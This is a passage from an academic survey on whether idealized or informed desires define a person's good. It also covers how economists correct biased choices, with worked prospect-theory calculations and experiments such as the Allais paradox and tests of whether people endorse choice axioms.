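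The careful ice cream test, with its clean palates and varied order, shows how such a procedure can avoid rigging. Even if the testers ran it double-blind and had no view about which flavor should win, they would still have good reason to keep toothpaste from spoiling the first taste, because it prevents the person from finding out what the ice cream is like. So one can have a reason to prefer one procedure to another without first deciding what the result should be.

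Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel, and his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, starts from the fact that such theories rarely count all of our actual responses and instead privilege some of them. One can press this point against Sobel by asking why accuracy should give a desire more authority, since the woman's present desire and her informed one would both be hers. A believer in independent value can say that the informed desire is a better guide to whether the marriage is worth having, but Sobel has to say that a desire's fitting its object matters in itself. For the doomed marriage, this seems a reasonable place to stop, since a subjectivist who preferred desires based on a false picture would have much more to explain.

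Sobel's answer is less convincing when information creates a desire. A person who tastes ice creams presumably wanted something enjoyable all along, and tasting only shows which flavor will provide it. Sobel considers this objection, but replies mainly that Enoch's own argument makes no exception for information about means. That reply works against Enoch, but the objection doesn't depend on Enoch's argument. David, who has never listened to music, has no desire for the festival that information could make more accurate. If hearing music gave him one, Sobel's argument would not by itself explain why that desire should count in the festival's favor now, before he has it.

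The argument also justifies at best one aspect of an idealized account of a person's good, as Kauppinen observes in *Fittingness and Idealization*. It doesn't directly support Smith's demand for unified desires, for example, because a person can picture every option accurately without having unified desires. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast. His earlier work suggests that this may happen often. He argued that nobody could learn what all of their possible first kisses would be like, because after a few of them no kiss could feel like a first one.

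### Judging a color in odd light

Marko Jurjako tries to show that improving a response can make sense even when the facts depend on responses. In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024), he defends an account of reasons on which a fact gives someone a reason to do something if and only if they are disposed to do it because of that fact when they are rational.

Jurjako first argues that any talk of reasons assumes that people can be wrong about them. In Williams's example, a man orders a gin and tonic, gets a glass of petrol and thinks he has a reason to drink it. A theory needs to distinguish correct responses from mistaken ones, and Jurjako says that idealization does this. He assumes only that some judgments about reasons can be mistaken, not which ones, so he isn't appealing to the right answers again. But the argument doesn't show that anyone needs to idealize intrinsic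 desires. Hubin's theory can also explain the man's mistake, because the petrol won't get him the drink he wants.

Jurjako's other argument uses color. Physically different mixtures of light can look the same to a normal observer, which is one reason some philosophers think that an object's color depends on how it looks to us. On this view, a car is red if it tends to look red to people with normal vision in normal conditions. Suppose a BMW looks blue to someone who sees it under orange light. If she knows that the lighting is odd, she will wait to see the car in normal light before judging its color. She has a reason to improve her viewing conditions even though the color depends on how the car looks, because how it looks under orange light may be a poor guide to how it looks in the conditions that determine its color.

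The comparison to a watch that sets the time is therefore misleading for many theories. Such a watch is like a view on which a car has whatever color it appears to have at each moment, and few people who think colors depend on observers hold that view. Enoch denied that even a revisionary account could use the natural reason for idealizing, but the color case suggests that it can.

But the analogy assumes that something already determines which conditions are the right ones. For color, Jurjako suggests daylight, since color vision probably helped our ancestors recognize food and mates, and would have done so most reliably by day. Unlike daylight, which is familiar to people, full information is a condition nobody has ever been in. If desires have normal conditions, they are probably closer to being calm and knowing the relevant facts than to being omniscient.

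Jurjako requires only a fairly modest kind of rationality. Replying to his critics in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), he says that this rationality is, at its most basic, close to skill in choosing means to one's ends. He leaves the details open for people to refine through experience, and does not assume that all rational people would agree.

Kauppinen offers a practical reason to idealize, which he traces to David Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their immediate desires get into trouble by their own standards, and end up with poor health, a broken marriage or garish wallpaper. So they learn to distrust some desires and rely on others, and the best point of view is the one from which they most reliably avoid these problems. Which one that is depends on the problem. An impartial spectator's point of view is suited to resolving conflicts between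 people, a good critic's to choosing what to read, and an ideal advisor's to looking after one's long-term interests.

This explains, without assuming any independent facts about value, why a sensible person would consult their informed desires. It is less clear that this supports defining their good by those desires. The trouble is largely that later desires go unsatisfied, which the simple desire theory already counts as bad, as Heathwood pointed out about the man with the cherry allergy. And someone whose bad choice has removed the desires that would have made them regret it never notices any trouble.

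These replies use idealization for different purposes, which may be part of the difficulty. In a talk at the University of Michigan, Dale Dorsey argued that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much its roles in a subjectivist theory can differ. He thinks subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. One could, for instance, idealize to find out what a person already cares about, or to replace it with something better. The first purpose is much easier to reconcile with the view that a person's own attitudes determine their good.

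### Choosing the procedure

Even with a good reason to idealize, we would still have to choose among many procedures. Human desires and beliefs are too tangled for us to add information and check that the person's goals stayed the same, as we could with a simple program that had its goals written down. And on a full-information account, the person's values are whatever the procedure outputs. *On the limits of idealized values* considers choosing a procedure independently of the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by their idealized ones.

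Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that is the same for everyone. Carlsmith is drawn to the thought that once someone has it, they have nothing left to learn from the world and the rest is up to them. In his simplest case, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that the puppy is an unconscious robot. Learning the facts would be enough to correct him. Betty's case is harder. She feels passionately about a cause, but only because she wants to impress a friend and fit in. Carlsmith supposes that she would reject the feeling if she knew this, but another woman might learn the same thing about herself and decide that the cause was worth supporting anyway. Both would have all the facts but disagree about whether a desire's origins count against it.

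Subjectivists who follow Hume should expect this, because they think that facts, even a complete set of them, can't tell anyone what to want for its own sake. The procedure therefore also needs rules for resolving conflicts among a person's desires, such as a rule for how much weight to give simple principles when they clash with strong intuitions about particular cases. One suggestion is to borrow whatever rules work in science, where we can check the results. But if simplicity is a virtue in physics because the truth there is often simple, it isn't clear why it should be one where there is no independent truth to find.

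Using a person's actual attitudes to decide how they should reflect avoids imposing outside standards on them. If Betty thinks that desires with embarrassing origins don't count, her procedure should discard them. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about what to want, and someone with no preferred method can't use it to settle the matter. This option also gives a person's views about reflection authority over their other attitudes and makes those views infallible. If the monk trusts only reflection that his abbot guides, his idealized self may never learn anything about kitchens, and nobody could say that he had chosen a bad way to reflect. In practice, people do revise their methods. Someone who found that their favorite way of reflecting would make them stop caring about their friends might well conclude that the method was flawed.

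One could choose a procedure for idealizing a person by asking which procedure they would choose if they were idealized, but answering that already requires a procedure for idealizing them. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

We could break the circle by accepting any self-ratifying procedure, meaning one that the person it produces would approve of, but Carlsmith concludes that this test is too easy to pass. If a procedure gives someone new values, they will want to promote those values. Using the procedure to define their good would do that, so they have a strong reason to approve of it. Even the brainwashing that leaves someone caring only about paperclips would pass.

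His example of the novel that turns altruists into egoists shows that passing the test is almost no evidence in a procedure's favor. An altruist who reads the novel would then approve of a procedure that includes it. If she never reads it, she could just as sincerely approve of a procedure that leaves it out, because she doesn't want it to corrupt her. Both procedures pass, but they lead to opposite advice about her income. Failing the test might still be a bad sign, since we would worry about a procedure if the person it produced regretted it.

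One could combine the person's actual and idealized attitudes, perhaps by having ten copies of the person think for a thousand years and check one another's reasoning. Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years, with more copies to check the checkers. Wherever the process stops, a longer one might catch a mistake it missed, so it is hard to see why that stopping point should define what is good for the person.

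A commenter on the essay proposes small steps instead, with the person at each step approving the next. This is better than self-ratification because the person approves each change before it happens. The altruist would probably refuse to read the novel if she knew what it would do to her. But many small changes can add up to one she would have refused, and the commenter accepts that even the simplest steps involve value judgments. They recommend the method as a useful guide but agree that it doesn't work as a definition.

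Carlsmith reaches a similar view. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self and its values, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to. On this view, idealized selves are only possible advisors, and the actual person decides how far to trust them. This makes the choice of idealization procedure less pressing, but it gives up the claim that any procedure defines a person's good.

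### A theorem about reflecting before choosing

Even without such a definition, a person might have good reason to work out what they value before they act. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect. It parallels I. J. Good's 1967 proof that, under certain conditions, free information about the world never lowers a rational agent's expected utility.

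People refine their values, in London and Mohseni's sense, when they distinguish between versions of an option that they had lumped together. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and think they can only divide it or fight over it. On reflection, the arborist realizes that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realizes that he mainly wants the rind.

Let *U*(*A*) be the value that a person now gives to their best option, *A*. Reflection will split *A* into two finer options, to which they will give the values *u*₁ and *u*₂. If they chose *A* without specifying which version, they would get the first with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*. The theorem assumes that:

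- *U*(*A*) equals the expected value of *qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂, so the person doesn't expect reflection to make *A* as a whole look better or worse.
- They think there is some chance that *u*₁ and *u*₂ will differ.
- Both versions are possible, so *q* is neither 0 nor 1.
- Reflection is free, and afterward they can choose either version.

Under these conditions, the expected value of the person's best option after reflection is strictly greater than *U*(*A*). This is because the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater whenever they differ. The person can therefore expect to do better by choosing the better version than by accepting a mixture of the two.

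Suppose the arborist gives dividing the orange a value of 6. She expects to discover that one share is worth 9 to her and the other 3, but she doesn't yet know which, and without reflection she is equally likely to get either. The average is 6, as the first assumption requires. If she reflects and then takes the share she prefers, she gets 9. London and Mohseni show that when she has to give something up to reflect, and each round brings a smaller gain than the last, she should continue until the next expected gain is worth less than what she would give up for it.

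Reflection may also help with conflicts that full information leaves unresolved. Someone torn between honesty and compassion might find a way of telling a painful truth that is more honest and more compassionate than anything they had considered, so they wouldn't have to decide how much each value matters. London and Mohseni prove that finding such an option has a positive probability if the person's uncertainty leaves room for one. They don't show that it is likely, and a person who finds no such option still has to weigh the two values.

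The theorem gives people a reason to reflect before they choose, but it does not answer Enoch's question of why the values people have after reflecting should have more authority than their earlier ones. It measures the benefit of reflection by those later values. The first assumption also excludes many of the cases in dispute. If the altruist expects the novel to make her value giving less, the theorem gives her no reason to read it.

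The assumptions can also hold when a person's values have not improved. Suppose the arborist takes a drug that makes her want either the seeds or the rind, at random and for no reason, so that she values one share at 9 and the other at 3. All four conditions hold, and by her new values she again gains 3. London and Mohseni set such cases aside by saying that they are modeling a more precise specification of commitments the person already endorses, not a transformation of their preferences. The restriction is sensible, but the mathematics does not distinguish reflection from the drug. To use the theorem to defend idealized desires, a subjectivist would first have to explain which changes make a person's values more precise and which merely replace them.

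## Removing biases from choice data in economics

Economists who try to correct people's choices also have to decide which changes correct a preference and which replace it. Thaler and Sunstein's standard in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003) closely resembles a full-information account. They regard a choice as inferior if the person would change it given "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of willpower".

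Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, use this standard to defend what they later called nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear without taking any away. In their best-known example, a cafeteria director finds that her customers' choices depend on the order of the food. She has to put it in some order, so she can't avoid influencing them, and she may as well try to make them better off. But she can't learn which order would do that by watching what they take, because their choices change with the order. In their book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein add that people should be better off "as judged by themselves", so she has to work out what her customers would take if nothing impaired their judgment, rather than rely on her own view of what they should eat.

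Read literally, this standard has the same flaw as the simplest full-information account. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that a cafeteria might move the desserts to a separate counter, to help diners who would resist temptation if the cake were not in front of them. A diner with perfect willpower would not need the separate counter, so the standard gives no reason to provide one. The standard works better if the cafeteria's director uses it to identify the foods diners would choose with perfect willpower, and treats the separate counter as a way to help actual diners choose those foods.

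Where a planner can't measure welfare directly, Thaler and Sunstein suggest indirect tests, such as choosing the default from which the fewest people opt out. They don't expect planners to simulate perfect choosers. They cite a study in which automatic enrollment raised initial participation in a retirement savings plan from 49 to 86 percent. Few employees leave such plans once enrolled, but that alone is weak evidence that they want to save, since inertia would keep them in almost any default. Most employees who have to sign up for themselves eventually do so, which is stronger evidence.

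In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call the general method preference purification. Economists treat choices that violate rational choice theory as mistakes, reconstruct the preferences the person would have revealed without those mistakes, and measure welfare by how well those preferences are satisfied. Sometimes this is uncontroversial. If two suppliers sell identical electricity and a complicated tariff leads someone to pick the more expensive one, we can safely assume they would rather pay less.

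Other inconsistencies don't show which choice was the mistake. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the mug or with the money. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being given a mug doesn't seem a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

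### A correction worked in numbers

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose a way to calculate the answer in medical decisions. Suppose a patient can either live with moderate back pain for certain or accept a treatment that gives full health with probability *p* and otherwise causes immediate death. An interviewer varies *p* until the patient is indifferent, which happens at *p* = 0.9.

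Let death be worth 0 and full health 1. According to expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The treatment is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and life with back pain is also worth 0.9.

Interviewers can also fix the probability and vary the certain outcome. The two methods should give the same values if people follow expected utility theory, but the values differ systematically. Bleichrodt and colleagues explain the difference with prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. They also judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and are loss averse.

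Suppose the patient's reference point is life with back pain, which has the unknown value *u*. Full health is then a gain of 1 − *u* and death a loss of *u*. The patient is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

*w*⁺(*p*) × (1 − *u*) = *λ* × *w*⁻(1 − *p*) × *u*

Here *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ convert the probabilities of gains and losses into the weights people give them, and *λ* is the extra weight on losses. Solving for *u* gives the formula that appears in a follow-up paper by Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*:

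*u* = *w*⁺(*p*) / [*w*⁺(*p*) + *λ* × *w*⁻(1 − *p*)]

The follow-up paper takes its weighting function from Tversky and Kahneman:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / [*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*]^(1/*γ*)

Their median estimates were *γ* = 0.61 for gains, *γ* = 0.69 for losses and *λ* = 2.25. These give the 0.9 chance of full health a weight of 0.712 and the 0.1 chance of death a weight of 0.170. The value of life with back pain is then 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or about 0.65. At that value, the weighted gain (0.712 × 0.35) and the weighted loss (2.25 × 0.170 × 0.65) are both about 0.249.

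The correction lowers the value because someone who exaggerates a small risk of death, and dreads it as a loss, but still accepts a risk of 10 percent must find the back pain worse than the raw answer suggests. Each adjustment accounts for part of the change:

| What the economist assumes about the patient | Value of life with back pain |
|---|---|
| Neither probability weighting nor loss aversion | 0.90 |
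| Probability weighting only | 0.81 |
| Loss aversion only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.65 |

The correction treats *u* as what the patient really values, and the distorted weights and the extra weight on losses as bias, though nothing the patient said supports this division. Bleichrodt and colleagues divide them this way because they consider expected utility theory the right theory of how people *should* choose under uncertainty, and that theory includes neither the distorted weights nor the extra weight on losses.

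The division can change a treatment decision. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the correction when nobody can go back and discuss the answers with the person. Suppose the patient is now unconscious, and the only available operation has a 75 percent chance of restoring full health and is otherwise fatal. The patient's own answer implies refusing any chance below 90 percent. But if life with back pain is worth only 0.65, the operation, with an expected value of 0.75, is better, and the doctor should perform it.

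Now suppose loss aversion is part of what the patient values and only the distorted probabilities are a mistake. A patient who weighted probabilities correctly but still counted losses 2.25 times would want at least an 81 percent chance of success, so the doctor should not operate. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *The Corrective Approach*, allow that loss aversion "could reflect a real preference". They would still remove it when measuring the value of health states, but would let policymakers give extra weight to preventing losses if they thought it appropriate. This is a sensible division of labor for a health ministry, but the doctor still has to decide whether this patient's loss aversion should count.

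The best evidence for the correction is that it makes different methods agree. It removed the discrepancy between the two kinds of gamble question in Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment. Lipman and colleagues report a similar result for gambles and time trade-offs, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in worse health. Before correction, one health state was worth 0.706 by gambles and 0.605 by time trade-offs. After correction, the values were 0.456 and 0.442. If a treatment costing €20,000 a year cured people in this state, using the corrected gamble value would lower its estimated cost per healthy year gained from about €68,000 to about €37,000.

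Agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that the corrected values are accurate. Lipman and colleagues warn that the correction may simply move all values toward the middle of the scale, which would bring the two methods' results closer together whatever people preferred. As of 2019, no country had adopted such corrections in its guidelines for economic evaluation.

Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023), in *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, showed 66 German students their own corrected and uncorrected values and asked which better matched their preferences. Most chose the uncorrected values, though the majority was statistically significant only for the mildest of three health states. The students also rated each state directly. For the middle state, their average rating was 0.63, compared with an average value of 0.73 before correction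 and 0.48 after. If we trust the ratings, the correction moved the value in the right direction but too far. The sample was small, and some students had trouble understanding the task.

### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. They describe every choice by the available options and its ancillary conditions. These conditions are features that may influence the person but that a planner regards as irrelevant to welfare, such as when the decision is made or which option is labeled the status quo. Bernheim and Rangel count *x* as better than *y* for someone only if that person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

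A student who behaved like the median student in both versions of the mug experiment would take the mug over $2 and take $10 over the mug, whether she was choosing or selling. At $5, she would take the money if she was choosing but keep the mug if she was selling. So the mug is better for her than $2 and worse than $10, but the mug and $5 are unranked. Bernheim and Rangel tell economists "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

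Their ranking can't run in a circle, as the majority vote among the monk's advisors did. If *x* were better than *y*, *y* better than *z*, and *z* better than *x*, each would rule out another. A person offered all three could then choose none of them, but people do choose something.

Economists can fill some of the gaps by first discarding suspect choices. As Infante and colleagues summarize the proposal, a choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision. For instance, we might discard a purchase someone made after misreading a label. Discarding choices can only remove conflicts, so the remaining choices rank at least as many options as before.

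It is often unclear which choices to discard. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who prefers *y* when choosing in advance but switches to *x* when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't settle which one to trust. The mug case is no easier to resolve, since neither group of students seems to have had trouble paying attention.

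Discarding choices is also in tension with Bernheim and Rangel's reason for respecting them. They suggest that choices provide guidance "because they are choices", not because they reveal some underlying objective. But then it isn't obvious why a confused choice should count for less than a clear one. The natural explanation is that a confused choice is a worse sign of what the person wants, but this relies on the hidden preferences that Bernheim and Rangel hoped to avoid.

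Their method is also more cautious than the prospect-theory correction, because it never replaces a real choice with a calculated preference. This makes it less likely to impose an economist's values. But it can't supply choices that people have never made, such as an informed choice by the orphan monk between the monastery and a kitchen.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an implausible picture of the human mind. In this picture, an inner rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell supplies the agent with poor information, makes mistakes in its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. To purify someone's preferences is to work out what the inner agent would have chosen if the shell had worked properly. (AI researchers who infer preferences from behavior often make a parallel assumption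 about planning.)

Psychologists have explained many of the faults in the shell, but Infante and colleagues complain that nobody has explained the inner agent. Economists assume that removing the faults will reveal consistent preferences, but consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do. Economists also cannot simply identify the agent with the slow, reflective system in Kahneman's account of the mind. That system evolved later than the fast, automatic one and mainly assists it, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

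The objection applies to the patient with back pain. The correction treats the distorted probability weights as an error, but the interviewer told the patient that the risk of death was 10 percent, and the patient would presumably repeat that figure if asked. Infante and colleagues make this point about lotteries. People whose choices violate expected utility theory may act as if they had false beliefs about the odds, but this doesn't show that they hold such beliefs or have reasoned badly.

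Infante and colleagues test whether perfect reasoning would remove the effects of context by imagining SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows everything in every publication and database. Otherwise he is exactly like Joe, an ordinary cafeteria customer who takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, Joe should get what SuperReasoner would choose. Infante and colleagues ask whether the display would still affect that choice.

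SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he might find that these facts don't determine which is better for him overall. He has Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to whichever is displayed in front. He can recognize that its position doesn't make it more valuable and still take it, because he has to take something and has no stronger reason to choose the other. Infante and colleagues find no principle of sound reasoning that he would violate. If there is none, correcting every fault in Joe's reasoning may not remove the influence of the display.

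If an economist insisted that a rational person must have a settled ranking of all the options, SuperReasoner could choose one arbitrarily. But Joe's director would have no way to discover that ranking, and it would hardly be a preference that Joe already had. People also don't need a complete ranking to avoid being exploited through a series of trades. Someone who refuses every exchange can't be exploited this way, even though no single ranking explains what they keep.

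The argument assumes that reason doesn't settle the choice between cake and fruit. Reason would settle it if Joe had a dangerous allergy to something in the cake and wanted above all to stay alive. SuperReasoner would then take the fruit wherever it was, and the director would have good grounds for moving it to the front. The argument is most damaging in everyday cases like cake and fruit, where nudges have the most influence because people have no strong preference. The director may still put the fruit in front for her customers' health, but she can't claim to be following a judgment they would all make if they reasoned perfectly.

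Infante and colleagues object to only some uses of the correction. A doctor could use it to *regularize* a patient's answers, making them fit a simple model well enough to reach a decision, without claiming to have found the patient's real preferences. Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes describe it in such modest terms, and they acknowledge that the existence of true preferences is controversial. But a doctor who claimed only to have regularized the answers would find it harder to justify an operation that the patient's own answer ruled out.

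### Hausman's reply and the continuing dispute

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of Infante and colleagues' main targets, defended preference purification in a 2012 book. He defines a preference as a person's ranking of options in light of everything they consider relevant. He treats preferences as evidence of well-being when people are well informed, concerned with their own interests and free of distortion, and purification lets economists use this evidence in more cases. But he denies that satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones, is what makes someone well off. Hausman is much less favorable to nudges, which he and Brynn Welch argue can reduce people's control over their own choices in a way that rational persuasion does not.

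In his reply, Hausman distinguishes and questions three criticisms: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that economists have little evidence of what they are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy their purified preferences. He also separates his view of welfare economics from the behavioral economists' claims. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticized.

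If purified preferences are only evidence of well-being, they don't have to be complete or already present in anybody's mind. SuperReasoner's indecision would show only that the evidence is sometimes inconclusive. But purification would then often fail to give economists what they want from it. Someone doing a cost-benefit analysis needs a price for the mug, and Hausman's view offers no obvious way to choose between $3.12 and $7.12.

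A later defense, *The econ within or the econ above*, tries to do without the inner agent by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality is reasoning well, and structural rationality is having attitudes that fit together. Economists can ask which preferences would be coherent without assuming that some part of the person has already worked them out. This seems a good answer to the psychological objection. But a student could make her valuations of the mug coherent by settling on $3, $7 or anything in between, so coherence alone doesn't identify the price she should use.

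*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles economists use to infer welfare from choices. The first is that what is good for a person does not vary with irrelevant context. The second, consumer sovereignty, is that the consumer's choices have authority. If the student's choices change with context, no fixed ranking can agree with all of them. Purifiers keep the ranking fixed and overrule some choices. Robert Sugden would instead judge policies by the opportunities they give people, and argues that citizens who know that context affects their choices may still want governments to respect those choices.

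The idea of correcting preferences still had defenders in 2025, including Fumagalli. His standard of information is more modest and doesn't require anyone to predict what SuperReasoner would do. But that standard is little help with the mug, because a student can know all about the mug, think carefully and still ask more to give it up than she would pay to get it. She might change her mind if someone pointed out the inconsistency, but only an experiment could show whether she would, and in which direction.

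## What people choose when they are informed or shown their errors

The statistician Leonard Savage once changed his mind after noticing an inconsistency in his own choices. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. Savage later wrote them out as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
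|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people, including Savage at first, prefer gamble 1 because it makes them rich for certain, and gamble 4 because its much larger prize is almost as likely as the prize in gamble 3. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble is chosen, and tickets 1 to 11 offer the same choice in both pairs. According to Savage's sure-thing principle, outcomes that will be the same whatever a person chooses should not affect the choice, so anyone who prefers gamble 1 should also prefer gamble 3. Once Savage saw this, he switched to gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

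Allais thought there was no error to correct, because a person may reasonably value the certainty of gamble 1, and gamble 3 offers no such certainty. The dispute matters for preference purification because Bleichrodt and colleagues used expected utility theory to correct patients' answers, and the sure-thing principle is one of that theory's axioms, or basic assumptions. If informed people reject the axiom, it is harder to describe the correction as giving them what they would want.

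### Arguments for and against the axiom

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage did. They gave 29 subjects a version of Allais's problem with imaginary prizes. Subjects who violated the principle then read an argument for it, and those who followed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When they chose again, violating the principle was still the most common response.

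In their second experiment, subjects read both arguments before choosing and rated the one against the axiom as more compelling, but most then followed the axiom in Allais's problem anyway, according to Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*.

Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the 1974 test with 147 subjects, who could win real money. Before reading anything, 60 violated the principle, and afterward 61 did, but 65 people had switched. Of the 60 initial violators, 32 came to follow the principle, while 33 of the 87 who had followed it came to violate it. The violations also became more systematic. The two kinds were about equally common at first, but afterward 50 of the 61 violators made the choices that Allais had defended.

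In a related experiment, subjects who saw both arguments switched about as often as those who saw only the opposing one, which suggests that the earlier subjects were not simply agreeing with whatever they had just read. Both arguments seem to persuade people on their merits, so more instruction in decision theory might not bring everyone to the same view.

### Rules that people endorse and then break

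Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted to follow, without giving them any arguments. The 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, considered six rules, or axioms, illustrated with colored circles that stood for unknown gambles. For example, one axiom requires that someone who chooses A over B and B over C also choose A over C. Subjects decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, and their payment could depend on the decision.

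On average, about 85 percent of subjects selected each axiom. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that gives C to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10 percent selected these control rules.

The subjects then made 33 choices among gambles that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations of the axioms. Those who had selected an axiom as one they wanted to follow violated it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

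Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. People could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Across 468 conflicts with the axioms, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 percent, dropped the axiom in 13 percent and changed nothing in 37 percent.

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as corrected mistakes, because people had more information when they revised than when they first chose. This interpretation is convincing for some axioms. When people's choices conflicted with the rule that they should choose the same way each time they face the same pair of gambles, they changed their choices to follow the rule in 79 percent of cases. They did so in only 34 percent of conflicts with the independence axiom, which is closely related to Savage's principle.

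A low rate of revision does not always mean that people reject an axiom on reflection. The most popular axiom, which 90 percent of people selected, favors a gamble that offers a better chance of winning at least any given amount. It is hard to think of a reason to violate this axiom, yet people changed their choices in only 29 percent of conflicts with it. They may have had trouble seeing how it applied, or have grown tired of revising.

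Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, using only the independence axiom and its opposite. Its results give much less support to the idea that people were correcting errors. People whose choices conflicted with the axiom changed them to fit it 31 percent of the time, and those who had selected the opposite rule changed choices that conflicted with it at the same rate. At least some people seem to revise their choices because they have a rule in front of them, whatever it requires.

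The subjects who reasoned better were divided over the axiom. The online subjects took a test of cognitive reflection, which consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the axiom about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36 percent against 17 percent), while those who scored above average did the two about equally often. This is only a correlation, but it matters because a full-information account would lead us to give more weight to people who reason better.

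Benjamin and colleagues suggest that this method produces more support for the axioms than Slovic and Tversky's did because abstract rules look simple and attractive. The experiment also doesn't remind people of reasons to break them, such as the regret they would feel if they gave up a certain fortune and won nothing. The control rules don't make up for this, because they are unattractive and don't give people a good reason to reject the axioms.

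### Reconsidering the same gamble

Benjamin and colleagues showed 596 Cornell students hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. They avoided stating any rule and presented the same investments in several forms. For instance, a student might see a 50 percent chance of reaching a second stage, with a 50 percent chance of a large income there, and later see this as a single 25 percent chance of that income.

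When a student chose differently in two such forms, the researchers showed the student both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Students could change either choice, both or neither. They also reconsidered some already consistent pairs, which shows how often people change an answer merely because someone asks about it. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later changed answers in consistent pairs only 1.9 percent of the time, but made inconsistent pairs consistent 46 percent of the time.

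Over the two sessions, these students' inconsistencies fell from 22.4 percent of those possible to 8.4 percent. Circular preferences fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. One kind of inconsistency, choosing differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier passed up a safe one, was about as common at the end (14.2 percent) as at the beginning (13.9 percent). Perhaps the students who did this thought the safe investment they had given up was relevant.

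The students' choices became much more consistent with one another within each session, but only slightly more stable between sessions. Their initial choices in the two sessions matched 68.1 percent of the time, and their final, reconsidered choices matched 72.2 percent of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement is reasonable, because most students faced different amounts of money in the second session. But even among those who faced the same amounts, the final choices matched only 77.7 percent of the time.

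Reconsidering also did not clearly make people more cautious or more willing to take risks. They chose the riskier investments slightly more often as the study went on, but Benjamin and colleagues, using a statistical model, attribute this to fewer random errors and find no systematic change in how much risk people wanted.

The students' explanations bear on whether they were correcting their preferences or replacing them. When they revised a choice, they said 45.7 percent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4 percent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that students had come to understand their preferences better, but it could equally mean that the questions gave them new ones. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects said the switched choices were "the ones that troubled me most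 to choose", which suggests that some people use a rule to decide questions they had not settled for themselves.

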